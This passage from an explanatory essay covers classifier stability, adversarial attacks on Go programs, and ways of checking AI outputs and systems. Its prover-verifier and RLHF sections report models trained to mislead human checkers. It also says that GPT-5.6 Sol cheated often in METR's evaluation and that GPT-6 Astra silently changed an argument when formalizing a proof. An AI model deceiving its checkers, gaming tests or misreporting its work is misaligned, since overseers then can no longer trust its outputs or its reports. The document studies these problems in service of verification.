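For systems whose input is numerical, such as image classifiers, a natural measure of stability is the smallest change to the input that alters the result. Suppose a classifier calculates a score and answers "yes" if the score is above a threshold. If moving the input by a distance d never moves the score by more than L × d, mathematicians call the classifier L-Lipschitz. An input whose score is m above the threshold then keeps its "yes" under any change smaller than m/L. With L = 5 and m = 0.2, for example, no change smaller than 0.04 can alter the result. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) describes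 how engineers use such bounds to guarantee the stability of existing classifiers and to train more stable ones. Text has no obvious equivalent of distance, so testers usually report how often an attacker succeeds with a given amount of effort.

Go supplied the best-known demonstration that a system with excellent average performance can still have a gross weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported that a program trained only to exploit KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, could reliably beat it because KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups of stones. One of the authors then learned the trick and beat a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help, though novices can easily learn to defend against it.

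Later defences have helped only in part. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) examined three of them. In the first, KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92% of games. A network from May 2024 still lost 56% of its games to a newer attacker, even with a very deep search before each move. The second defence alternated training in attack and defence for nine rounds, and produced a program that resisted all but the last of the attackers it had faced in training. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it 81% of the time. The third defence, changing the type of neural network, did not remove the weakness either.

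The defended programs would have looked stable to anyone who tested them only with the old attack. Similarly, an insurer that blocks a known misleading phrase and then retests with only that phrase would learn little about whether a different phrase could mislead its system.

### Accurate networks that must be unstable

Thesing and colleagues, who devised the thought experiment with the blue line on the fire trucks, conjectured that such false clues make neural networks unstable. *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proved that for certain problems ordinary training cannot produce a network that is both accurate and stable, even though such networks exist.

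Their theorem concerns networks that receive at least two numbers between 0 and 1 and have to answer 0 or 1. The networks are built from ReLUs, simple units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The designer fixes the number of layers, and the number of units in each, before training. For an infinite collection of problems, suitable distributions of data and a large enough sample, three statements hold together with high probability:

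1. Some network of the chosen size minimizes the training error and is right on every training and validation point.
2. Every network of that size, whatever the training method, goes wrong very close to at least q of those points. One and the same change, to no more than two of the input numbers, is enough for all q of them. However small a change one names in advance, there are distributions for which a smaller one suffices.
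3. A network of a different size is right on all the points and on everything within a small distance of them.

The sample is large enough if

r + s ≥ C · max{p⁻³, q^(3/2) · [(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) … (N_(L−1) + 1)]^(3/2)}

where r and s are the numbers of training and validation points, p is the permitted probability that the statements fail, N₁ to N_(L−1) are the numbers of units in the hidden layers, and C is a constant.

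The proof relies on a misleading clue in the data. The right answer depends only on the first input number, x₁. For a constant a, it is 1 if a/x₁, rounded up, is odd, and 0 otherwise, so it switches more and more often as x₁ approaches zero. But in the data the second number equals some tiny δ whenever the answer is 1 and zero whenever it is 0, so even a small network can get every case right from that number alone. Subtracting δ from the second number then makes the network mistake every 1 for a 0, although the right answers have not changed. Without the clue, the network would have to track how the answer switches as x₁ changes. A ReLU network of fixed size can bend its output only a limited number of times, and a large enough sample contains more switches than it can follow. A bigger network could follow them, which is why the stable network's size has to depend on the data.

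This explains how a search for accuracy can lead to instability, but it has limited relevance to the systems people use today. Few real problems have answers that alternate so rapidly. The required sample also becomes extremely large for large networks. With two hidden layers of 100 units, the bracketed term alone is about a million. With ten layers of 1,000 units, it is about 10⁴⁵, far more than the number of examples in any data set. The theorem does not apply to samples below the required size. It also does not cover changes of wording or the networks behind language models, which have a different structure. Bastounis and colleagues say that instability may be curable if the method is changed to let a network's size vary.

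### Equal scores, different behaviour

However, varying the size may not be enough. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023) proves that, for large families of data distributions, a network can make no errors in training or validation but still be unstable near almost half of the data. It also proves that a stable network with the same architecture fits the same data equally well. The two networks can have almost identical internal settings. Since both achieve the lowest possible training error, a procedure that uses only that error may have no basis for choosing the stable one.

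In 2020, D'Amour and co-authors described a broader version of this problem, which they called "underspecification". Models produced by the same training procedure can have equal scores on ordinary test data but behave differently in stress tests, which test them under unusual conditions. The training data and the score don't determine which of these models the procedure will produce, so the result depends on chance details of training.

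Underspecification matters most when the kind of cases changes. The networks that recognized COVID-19 by the source of the X-ray did well until they were given images from new hospitals. Similarly, two versions of the claims assistant might both score 92% on the past claims, but only one might cope with a newly introduced flood clause. The insurer could not tell which one from their scores. It would have to write or collect flood claims, measure both versions on them, and compare each result with the original 92%. Such a test covers only the changes that somebody has thought of.

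### Retraining on slightly different data

In 2002, Bousquet and Elisseeff defined a form of stability that belongs to a training procedure and not to any one trained system. Train a system on a set S of m examples, then remove example i and train again. The procedure has uniform stability β if

|ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_(S∖i), z)| ≤ β

for every such set S, every example i and every possible case z. Here A_S is the system that results from training on S, A_(S∖i) is the one that results without example i, and ℓ is the error on case z.

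Two crude ways of learning from past claims illustrate the definition. If a program estimates the cost of a repair by averaging m past costs, on a scale from 0 to 1, removing one past claim changes the estimate by at most 1/m. Its β is 1/m if ℓ is the absolute error, so it shrinks as the data grow. A program that copies the decision on the most similar past claim may reverse its decision when that claim is removed, so its β is 1 however many claims it has. A procedure whose β shrinks quickly also yields systems that perform nearly as well on new cases as on their training data.

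The theory of stability for deep networks is still incomplete. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies networks that fit their training data exactly with the smallest possible weights. It proves that these networks are stable if they contain a stable block of layers followed by a low-rank layer, which compresses its input into a few dimensions. Without the low-rank layer, later layers can make the network unstable despite the stable block.

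Nobody can compute β for a commercial language model, and an insurer that rents one can't retrain it. But the insurer can save the assistant's decisions on the 500 claims and compare them one by one with the new decisions whenever the supplier changes the model. Comparing total scores is not enough, because two versions that each decide 460 claims correctly may disagree on as many as 80 if their 40 errors are on different claims.

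### Whether stability costs accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that accuracy and resistance to attack can conflict in principle. Suppose a classifier has one strong clue, which is right in 95% of cases and unaffected by small changes to the input, and a great many weak clues, each barely better than chance. By averaging the weak clues, it can be right almost every time. But an attacker who shifts each of them slightly can reverse the average and make the classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that resists this attack must rely on the strong clue, so it can't be right more than 95% of the time.

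Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that, in common image collections, pictures of different things lie further apart than the attacks in question can reach, so a classifier could in principle be right about both the original pictures and the altered ones. On this view, the accuracy lost when people train for stability is due to their methods.

The theorem of Bastounis and colleagues partly supports both sides. Its third statement is that an accurate and stable network exists, which is consistent with the reply. Its second implies that, within a fixed size, training against attacks can increase stability only by reducing accuracy. The reply offers limited reassurance, because Tseng and colleagues see no fundamental conflict in Go between playing well and resisting attack, and the defences still failed. The Princeton figures show no obvious trade-off between accuracy and stability under ordinary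 rewording. The most accurate agent kept 90% of its accuracy on reworded tasks, while one with 52.8% accuracy kept only 76%.

Both arguments can be right, because they are about different problems. Accuracy and stability conflict when a fragile clue carries information that the sturdier clues lack. If badly spelled claims are slightly more often invalid, an assistant that considers spelling will decide a few more claims correctly, but it will also treat claims for the same burst pipe differently depending on who typed the form. The insurer has to decide whether spelling should count at all before it can weigh the gain in accuracy against the loss of stability.

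## Verifying an output: checking an answer without redoing the work

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. Output verification is most useful for answers like this, which take far less work to check than to find. The result of the multiplication does not depend on who proposed the numbers, so a checker who distrusts the source can still accept the answer. Such a check also gives an adjuster evidence about the particular decision in front of her, which the assistant's score of 92% does not.

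How widely this asymmetry holds is a major open question in computer science. The P versus NP problem, as Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* explains it, is whether problems whose solutions are easy to check are also easy to solve. In the standard example, each of many variables must be set to "yes" or "no" so that a long list of conditions all hold. Checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the list, but finding one seems to be much harder. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI claimed in October 2026 that its model had found a faster method. According to Inc. Russia, three complexity theorists are coordinating the review of that claim, and two of them helped to formulate the hypothesis. If they confirm it, finding a solution will take less time in the worst case, but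 P versus NP will still be open.

Checking may also be easier than solving for only one of the two answers to a yes-or-no question. When the question is whether any choice meets a set of conditions, a single choice that meets them all proves that the answer is yes. Proving that the answer is no requires ruling out every possibility, and the proof may be enormous.

### Four measures of a checker

Suppose an adjuster checks each of the assistant's 500 decisions by reading the clause it cites. Each check takes her 4 minutes, while deciding a claim from scratch takes her 20. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.) Four measures describe her checking.

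| Measure | Definition | The adjuster |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | share of wrong answers that the checker rejects | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| False rejection rate | share of right answers that the checker rejects | 23 of 460 (5%) |
| Relative cost | time to check an answer, divided by time to do the task | 4 of 20 minutes (0.2) |
| Coverage | share of outputs that the checker can check at all | 500 of 500 (100%) |

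She accepts 447 decisions, and 437 of them (97.8%) are right. She rejects the other 53 and decides those claims from scratch. This takes her 500 × 4 + 53 × 20 = 3,060 minutes, compared with 10,000 minutes to decide every claim by hand. If she decides those 53 claims correctly, 490 of the 500 customers get the correct result.

More generally, let p be the system's success rate, c the catch rate, f the false rejection rate, k the relative cost and v the coverage. If the system does equally well on the cases that the checker can't check, then

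share of accepted answers that are right = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

time, as a fraction of doing everything by hand = v[k + pf + (1 − p)c] + (1 − v)

The first formula shows that the 97.8% depends on the assistant's accuracy and not only on the adjuster. If the assistant were right only half the time and the adjuster kept the same habits, 79% of the decisions she accepted would be right. The second formula shows how incomplete coverage adds to her time. If a fifth of the decisions came without a clause, she would have to decide those from scratch, and her total would rise from 3,060 to about 4,450 minutes.

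The catch rate is the hardest of the four to measure, because a good system makes few errors. With 40 wrong decisions in the sample, the Wilson interval for the adjuster's 75% catch rate runs from about 60% to 86%. The insurer could narrow the interval by adding known errors to the decisions she checks, provided they resemble the assistant's real errors.

A second adjuster may catch fewer than three-quarters of the ten errors that the first one missed, because having more people repeat the same check does little to catch errors that the check can't detect. Suppose a policy covers burst pipes in one clause and, twelve pages later, excludes houses that have stood empty for a month. Every adjuster who reads only the clause on burst pipes will wrongly approve a claim for a pipe that burst in a house left empty that long.

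### Proof assistants

Proof assistants are the strongest checkers in use, but they work only on statements that someone can write in a formal language. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that the way grocers stack oranges is the densest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with long computer calculations. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the whole proof after years of review, and Hales set out to have a computer check it. He and a large team finished the formal version in 2014.

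The method relies on a correspondence between logic and programming that treats a statement as a type (a description of what kind of thing a program produces) and a proof as a program of that type. Lean, the proof assistant that most AI companies use for mathematics, reduces a proof to elementary steps. A small piece of its code, the kernel, then checks each step against basic logical rules. An error in an AI model's reasoning can't get past the kernel unless the kernel has a bug. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

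A Lean file can compile even when a proof is incomplete, because Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof. When OpenAI released formal proofs of ten results in August 2026, Quartz (2026) took the absence of any "sorry" to mean that every step had passed. A complete proof must contain no "sorry", but a careful checker also looks for extra axioms, since an author could assume the difficult part as an axiom.

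### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. It was the largest trial so far of how mathematicians check an AI system's output. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised formal versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. Two counts put Lean's coverage at less than half of the release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the 372 results had a complete Lean proof, while *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) counts 162 verified manuscripts, or 22% of the 722. Both figures can be right, because most results come with more than one manuscript.

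People need to check the remaining proofs. Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction on which the other two depended. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but this figure is not an estimate of the error rate, since few people can have read much of the release by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the part that Lean has not checked.

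Human review has been slow and patchy. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but could not make sense of the paper. The article also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about one of the prominent results, called it "a serious hallucination". A second language model can check every proof at low cost, but its verdicts are weak evidence until somebody has measured how many wrong proofs it catches and how many right ones it rejects.

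Proofs in ordinary prose can even take more effort to check than to produce. OpenAI's manuscripts took, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In February, AI systems had attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems, and Scientific American reported that experts would need days to vet the submissions, some of which looked credible at first but soon came under question. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

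The model's success rate also affects what share of the accepted proofs are right. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed the model about 4,000 problems and claims results on 372. Suppose a model produced a plausible proof for every problem and one in ten was right. If a checker had the invented adjuster's catch rate and false rejection rate, only 30% of the proofs it accepted would be right. Lean's catch rate is so close to 100% that the model's low success rate hardly matters for the formal proofs.

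### Why a checked proof can prove the wrong thing

Lean can establish that a formal proof proves a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because no such primes exist, so Lean would accept a proof of it. Such mistakes are easy to make in a long definition. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0, and an author who forgets this may prove a different theorem from the one they intended. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after OpenAI's release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

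Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When asked for the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. A user who assumed that Lean had verified the written argument would have been wrong.

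Bastounis and colleagues' larger example is OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The proof concludes that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds the derivatives of a solution up to order m by those of the input up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the formal proof, written in Lean, is weaker because it needs derivatives of the input up to order m + 5. Elsewhere, the formal proof uses a different argument to reach a different bound. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

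The theorem is therefore well supported, but the paper is less so. A mathematician who cites the final result can rely on Lean, but one who borrows the lemma with m + 4 derivatives is using a claim that Lean has not checked. Some tools are designed in a way that makes such mismatches between the written proof and the checked proof likely. According to Mint's *AI models could offer mathematicians a common language*, Harmonic's Aristotle tries to repair small errors and fill gaps in the proofs it verifies. This helps an author who wants a correct proof, but a referee who wants to know whether the submitted proof was correct needs a list of the repairs.

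Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem no program can always solve. An algorithm could still translate most real texts faithfully. People can also check a short statement by reading it. OpenAI's most celebrated formal result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the spacing of the prime numbers. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so there are few places for a mistake.

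### Proofs that no person can read

When a computer checks a proof, a person may only need to read the statement being proved. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem with a proof about 200 terabytes long. The problem is whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

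One half of that answer is much easier to check than the other. For 7,824, Heule and colleagues could give a colouring, and a laptop can check its triples in moments. For 7,825, they had to rule out all 2^7825 colourings. They split the problem into about a million cases and ran a program on each, using 800 processor cores for about two days. The program recorded its deductions in a format that a much simpler program could check. They published a 68-gigabyte compressed version of the proof, and *Nature* estimated at the time that reconstructing and checking it would take about 30,000 hours of processor time. That is nearly as much as the roughly 38,000 hours 800 cores use in two days to find the proof.

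The check was still worth having because the program that finds such a proof is large and full of clever shortcuts, any of which could hide a bug, while the program that checks it is small enough for experts to scrutinize. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp later verified the result with a checker that they had proved correct in another proof assistant, Coq. A check that takes a lot of computation relative to finding the answer can therefore still be worthwhile if it reduces what people have to trust.

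The same division of labour now applies to the most famous problem in number theory. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and he published no conventional paper with the argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

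1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same raw proof.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

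Mathematicians check the first and third of these to guard against a valid proof of the wrong statement. In this case, checking took far less time than producing the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude spent about six weeks on the work. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes a re-check in which Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files and ran independent checkers on the proof. One accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. He also found that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms.

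The new proof also implies OpenAI's result that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, because the Riemann hypothesis puts the real part of all the relevant zeros at 1/2. But it reaches that result by a separate route, so it doesn't show that the arguments in OpenAI's 199-page manuscript are correct. Certification also doesn't guarantee understanding, and Alpöge says he doesn't yet follow every argument in his own proof.

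### Program tests

Programmers usually check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right ones, rather than by proving it correct. This takes little effort and catches many errors, but a wrong program passes if it happens to be right on those inputs. Suppose the insurer asks a model for a function that calculates payouts when the customer bears the first £250 of any loss, and the model writes "cost minus 250". Tests with losses of £500, £900 and £2,000 all pass. But a customer with a loss of £100 should receive nothing, and the program returns −£150, which a payment system might treat as a debt.

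*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu et al., 2023) measured how often faulty code passes its tests. Liu and colleagues took HumanEval, then a standard benchmark of 164 small programming problems, and generated about 80 times as many tests for it. The models' measured success rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model had, because the extra tests exposed faults in the code that the original ones had missed.

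Larger tasks have the same weakness. In *UTBoost* (2025), Yu and colleagues used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench, the larger set from which SWE-bench Verified comes. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong repairs that had counted as passes. On SWE-bench Verified, the corrections affected 24.4% of leaderboard entries and changed 11 rankings. Both studies can give only a lower bound on the number of wrong programs, because even the stronger tests can miss errors.

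The share of errors that a test suite catches can also fall after someone has measured it. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can teach it to exploit whatever the tests miss, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often in METR's evaluation. A test suite that caught most ordinary mistakes may therefore catch few of the errors that remain after such training. Keeping some tests secret helps, as long as the model can't find them. The insurer would need other methods to verify the system for all inputs.

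### Cited sources

A reader can check a citation by confirming that the source exists, that it supports the claim, and that no other evidence refutes the claim. Each check takes much more work than the one before.

A program can do most of the checking needed to confirm that a source exists. Retraction Watch reports that Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for invented references. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. An insurer can eliminate invented citations because a few lines of code can confirm that the cited clause is in the customer's policy.

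Real sources often fail to support the claims they are cited for. In the largest study of this in medicine, *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025), seven language models answered 800 medical questions with sources. A system called SourceCheckup split the answers into about 58,000 pairs of statement and source, and used a language model to judge whether each source supported its statement. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not fully support. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

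An unsupported statement may still be true, so these are not error rates. The judge was a language model, although it agreed with the consensus of a panel of doctors nearly nine times in ten. Newer systems may well cite better than those in the study. If 30% of statements lacked support and were spread randomly across answers, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported. More than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported, so the unsupported statements probably cluster in certain answers. A reader who finds one therefore has good reason to check the rest of that answer.

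A citation can support a claim and still mislead. The policy covers burst pipes under the cited clause, but it excludes empty houses elsewhere. To find that exclusion, the adjuster would have to search the whole policy, which would increase her checking time from 4 minutes towards 20.

When a company leaves checking to its users, they bear the burden. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria for *Alignment Debt*. Among those who had received unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified the answers they got from AI, compared with 80.8% of the others. These figures are self-reported, and the survey did not measure how many errors users caught. Local reference works can be scarce and mobile data expensive in both countries, so the same check may take more effort and money in Lagos than in London.

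### Solutions written for a checker

Readers have long used the quality of the writing as a rough check on a proof. Terence Tao of UCLA told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, but that AI had "broken that signal". He said a model's wrong answers "will always look convincing". Researchers have therefore tried to train models to write solutions whose errors are easier to see.

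The best-known attempt is *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), by Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI. A strong model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether each solution was correct. The prover earned a reward for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, but these had to be correct in its "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. The researchers retrained the verifier on the new solutions over several rounds. The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover learned to write solutions that the verifier could judge correctly.

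Kirchner and colleagues then gave the solutions to people with limited time. As training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although the training had used no human judgements. They judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, so the training had also made that prover better at deceiving people. Rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions less clear, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. But training for clarity improved the model's accuracy less than training for correct answers alone, a difference the paper calls a "legibility tax".

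In a study published two months later, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models by rewarding answers that hurried human checkers approved. The models got no better at the tasks, but the training raised the share of wrong answers that the checkers accepted by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems.

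Later work has been mostly theoretical. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), by Hammond and Adam-Day, brought prover-verifier games into a common framework and tested several versions on a problem about graphs and on finding faults in code. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate meant to stop a dishonest model from hiding an error among so many sub-arguments that no one can find it. The original experiment used problems with known answers, where people least need help. It is unknown whether its method works on research mathematics, and OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 suggest that the company has yet to solve the problem in practice. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts "AI garbage", according to Infobae.

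### Outputs with no available check

Sometimes an output can't be checked simply because its owner won't release it. In October 2026 OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. Hindustan Times reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI is withholding it while five physicists decide what to do with it. Until the proof is released, no one else can check any of it, however easy checking might be.

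Long-range forecasts are harder to check because nobody knows the answer yet. If the insurer asks a model how many flood claims it will receive in 2050, it can't check the answer for more than twenty years, but it can check whether the model's forecasts agree with one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Paleka and colleagues, measures disagreement by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning. For each candidate, the trader can sell a 60-cent bet that pays $1 if that candidate wins. She collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. On questions whose answers were already known, the more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

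Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, but we don't know how likely the test is to catch an error in any single forecast. A model that always gives both candidates a 50% chance passes, even though its forecasts give no information about who will win. The correlation also comes from questions that resolved soon, and it may be weaker for forecasts decades ahead.

Risk assessments pose a similar problem, because the text doesn't reveal which hazards were overlooked. In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2026) argue that there is currently no viable way to verify them reliably. They propose checking the argument instead of the conclusion. Their software splits an assessment into claims, identifies which ones support or attack others, and flags any that conflict with a list of known facts. It scored 94.4 out of 100 at finding where claims begin and end in student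 essays, and 0.81 out of 1 at classifying the relations between claims in short texts. Those scores measure how well it recovers the structure of an argument. Cakar and Kristensson have not shown how many bad risk assessments it would catch, which would require testing it on assessments with known errors.

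## Verifying a system: proofs, tests and records

Checking answers one at a time gives the insurer no evidence about future claims. Before it lets the assistant reject claims without an adjuster, it needs evidence about every answer the assistant might give. If a customer disputes a rejection a year later, it needs evidence about what the assistant did on the day of the rejection. Proofs can cover every input in a stated range, while tests cover only a sample but work on systems too large or too loosely defined for proof. Records cover what has already happened.

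### How a proof about a network works

A proof about a neural network usually has the form "for every input in this region, the output satisfies this specification". For an image classifier, the region might contain every picture that differs from a certain photograph of a stop sign by at most two steps in each colour value, and the specification might be that the answer is "stop sign". Nobody could test all these pictures, because even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and if each can take five settings, there are 5^3072 pictures.

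A network with two units is enough to show how one can avoid trying them all. It takes two numbers, a and b, and computes

y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Suppose that a lies between 1 and 2, that b lies between 0 and 1, and that the specification is y ≥ 0.

The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. The sum a + b lies between 1 and 3, and the difference a − b lies between 0 and 2. ReLU leaves both ranges unchanged. Subtracting the ranges gives a lowest value of 1 − 2 = −1 and a highest value of 3 − 0 = 3, so this method cannot prove that y ≥ 0. The bounds are loose because the method treats the two ranges as independent, but for y to be −1, a would have to be 1 in one unit and 2 in the other.

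Keeping the symbols avoids this. Neither a + b nor a − b is ever negative here, so each ReLU outputs its input unchanged, and y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b. Since b lies between 0 and 1, y lies between 0 and 2, which proves the specification.

The algebra is harder if a can be as low as 0, because a − b is then sometimes negative, which makes its ReLU output zero. Interval bounds now give y ≥ −2. Bound propagation, the method behind the fastest verification tools, replaces this ReLU with a straight line that its output never exceeds, here 2(a − b + 1)/3. This gives y ≥ a/3 + 5b/3 − 2/3, whose lowest value is −2/3. The bound is tighter but still too low to prove the specification, so the next step is to split the region. Where a ≥ b, y = 2b as before. Where a < b, the ReLU outputs zero and y = a + b. Neither expression can be negative, so the specification holds everywhere.

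An exact solver does this splitting systematically. It treats each switching unit as a choice between two linear cases and searches for an input that violates the specification. Such an input is a counterexample, and the specification is proved if the solver rules out a violation in every case. Each switching unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units allow up to 2^300, or about 10^90. The best tools therefore propagate bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose.

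### From aircraft networks to the 2026 competition

The standard early case was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Its designers experimented with replacing a very large table of advice with 45 small neural networks. Each network has 300 units, takes five numbers describing the two aircraft's situation, and scores five possible advisories. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One is, roughly, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Their solver took from seconds to days per question and did not finish some of them.

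Verification tools are now much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. A counterexample is useful too, because engineers can examine the exact situation in which the network gives bad advice.

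The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (93.8%). This slightly overstates what such tools can do, because 1,080 of the problems came from a benchmark of tiny networks called safeNLP, and the winner solved all of those. It solved 90.9% of the rest. Its results varied a great deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters in each network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
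|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every problem on VGG-16, the largest network, but some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they use attention, the mechanism behind language models, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. The benchmark's designers had also removed the easiest problems. A large language model combines the difficulty of attention with hundreds of billions of parameters.

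The safeNLP benchmark is most similar to the claims assistant because it concerns text. A language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a small network then decides, for example, whether the speaker is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers generated paraphrases of each sentence, turned those into numbers too, and used the smallest box containing them all as the region. The winner found counterexamples in 61% of the boxes. But a counterexample is a point in a box, and it may not correspond to any sentence. A proof does not cover paraphrases that fall outside the box, or the language model that produces the numbers.

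Verifiers are programs and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect or unsupported result, and one tool with a late bug returned 955 of them. The organizers usually do not know the right answers in advance, so they check each counterexample by running the network on it. False reports of proof are harder to detect. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. The designers had removed most of the problems for which they could find a counterexample, so even a tool that always answered "proved" would have been hard to detect.

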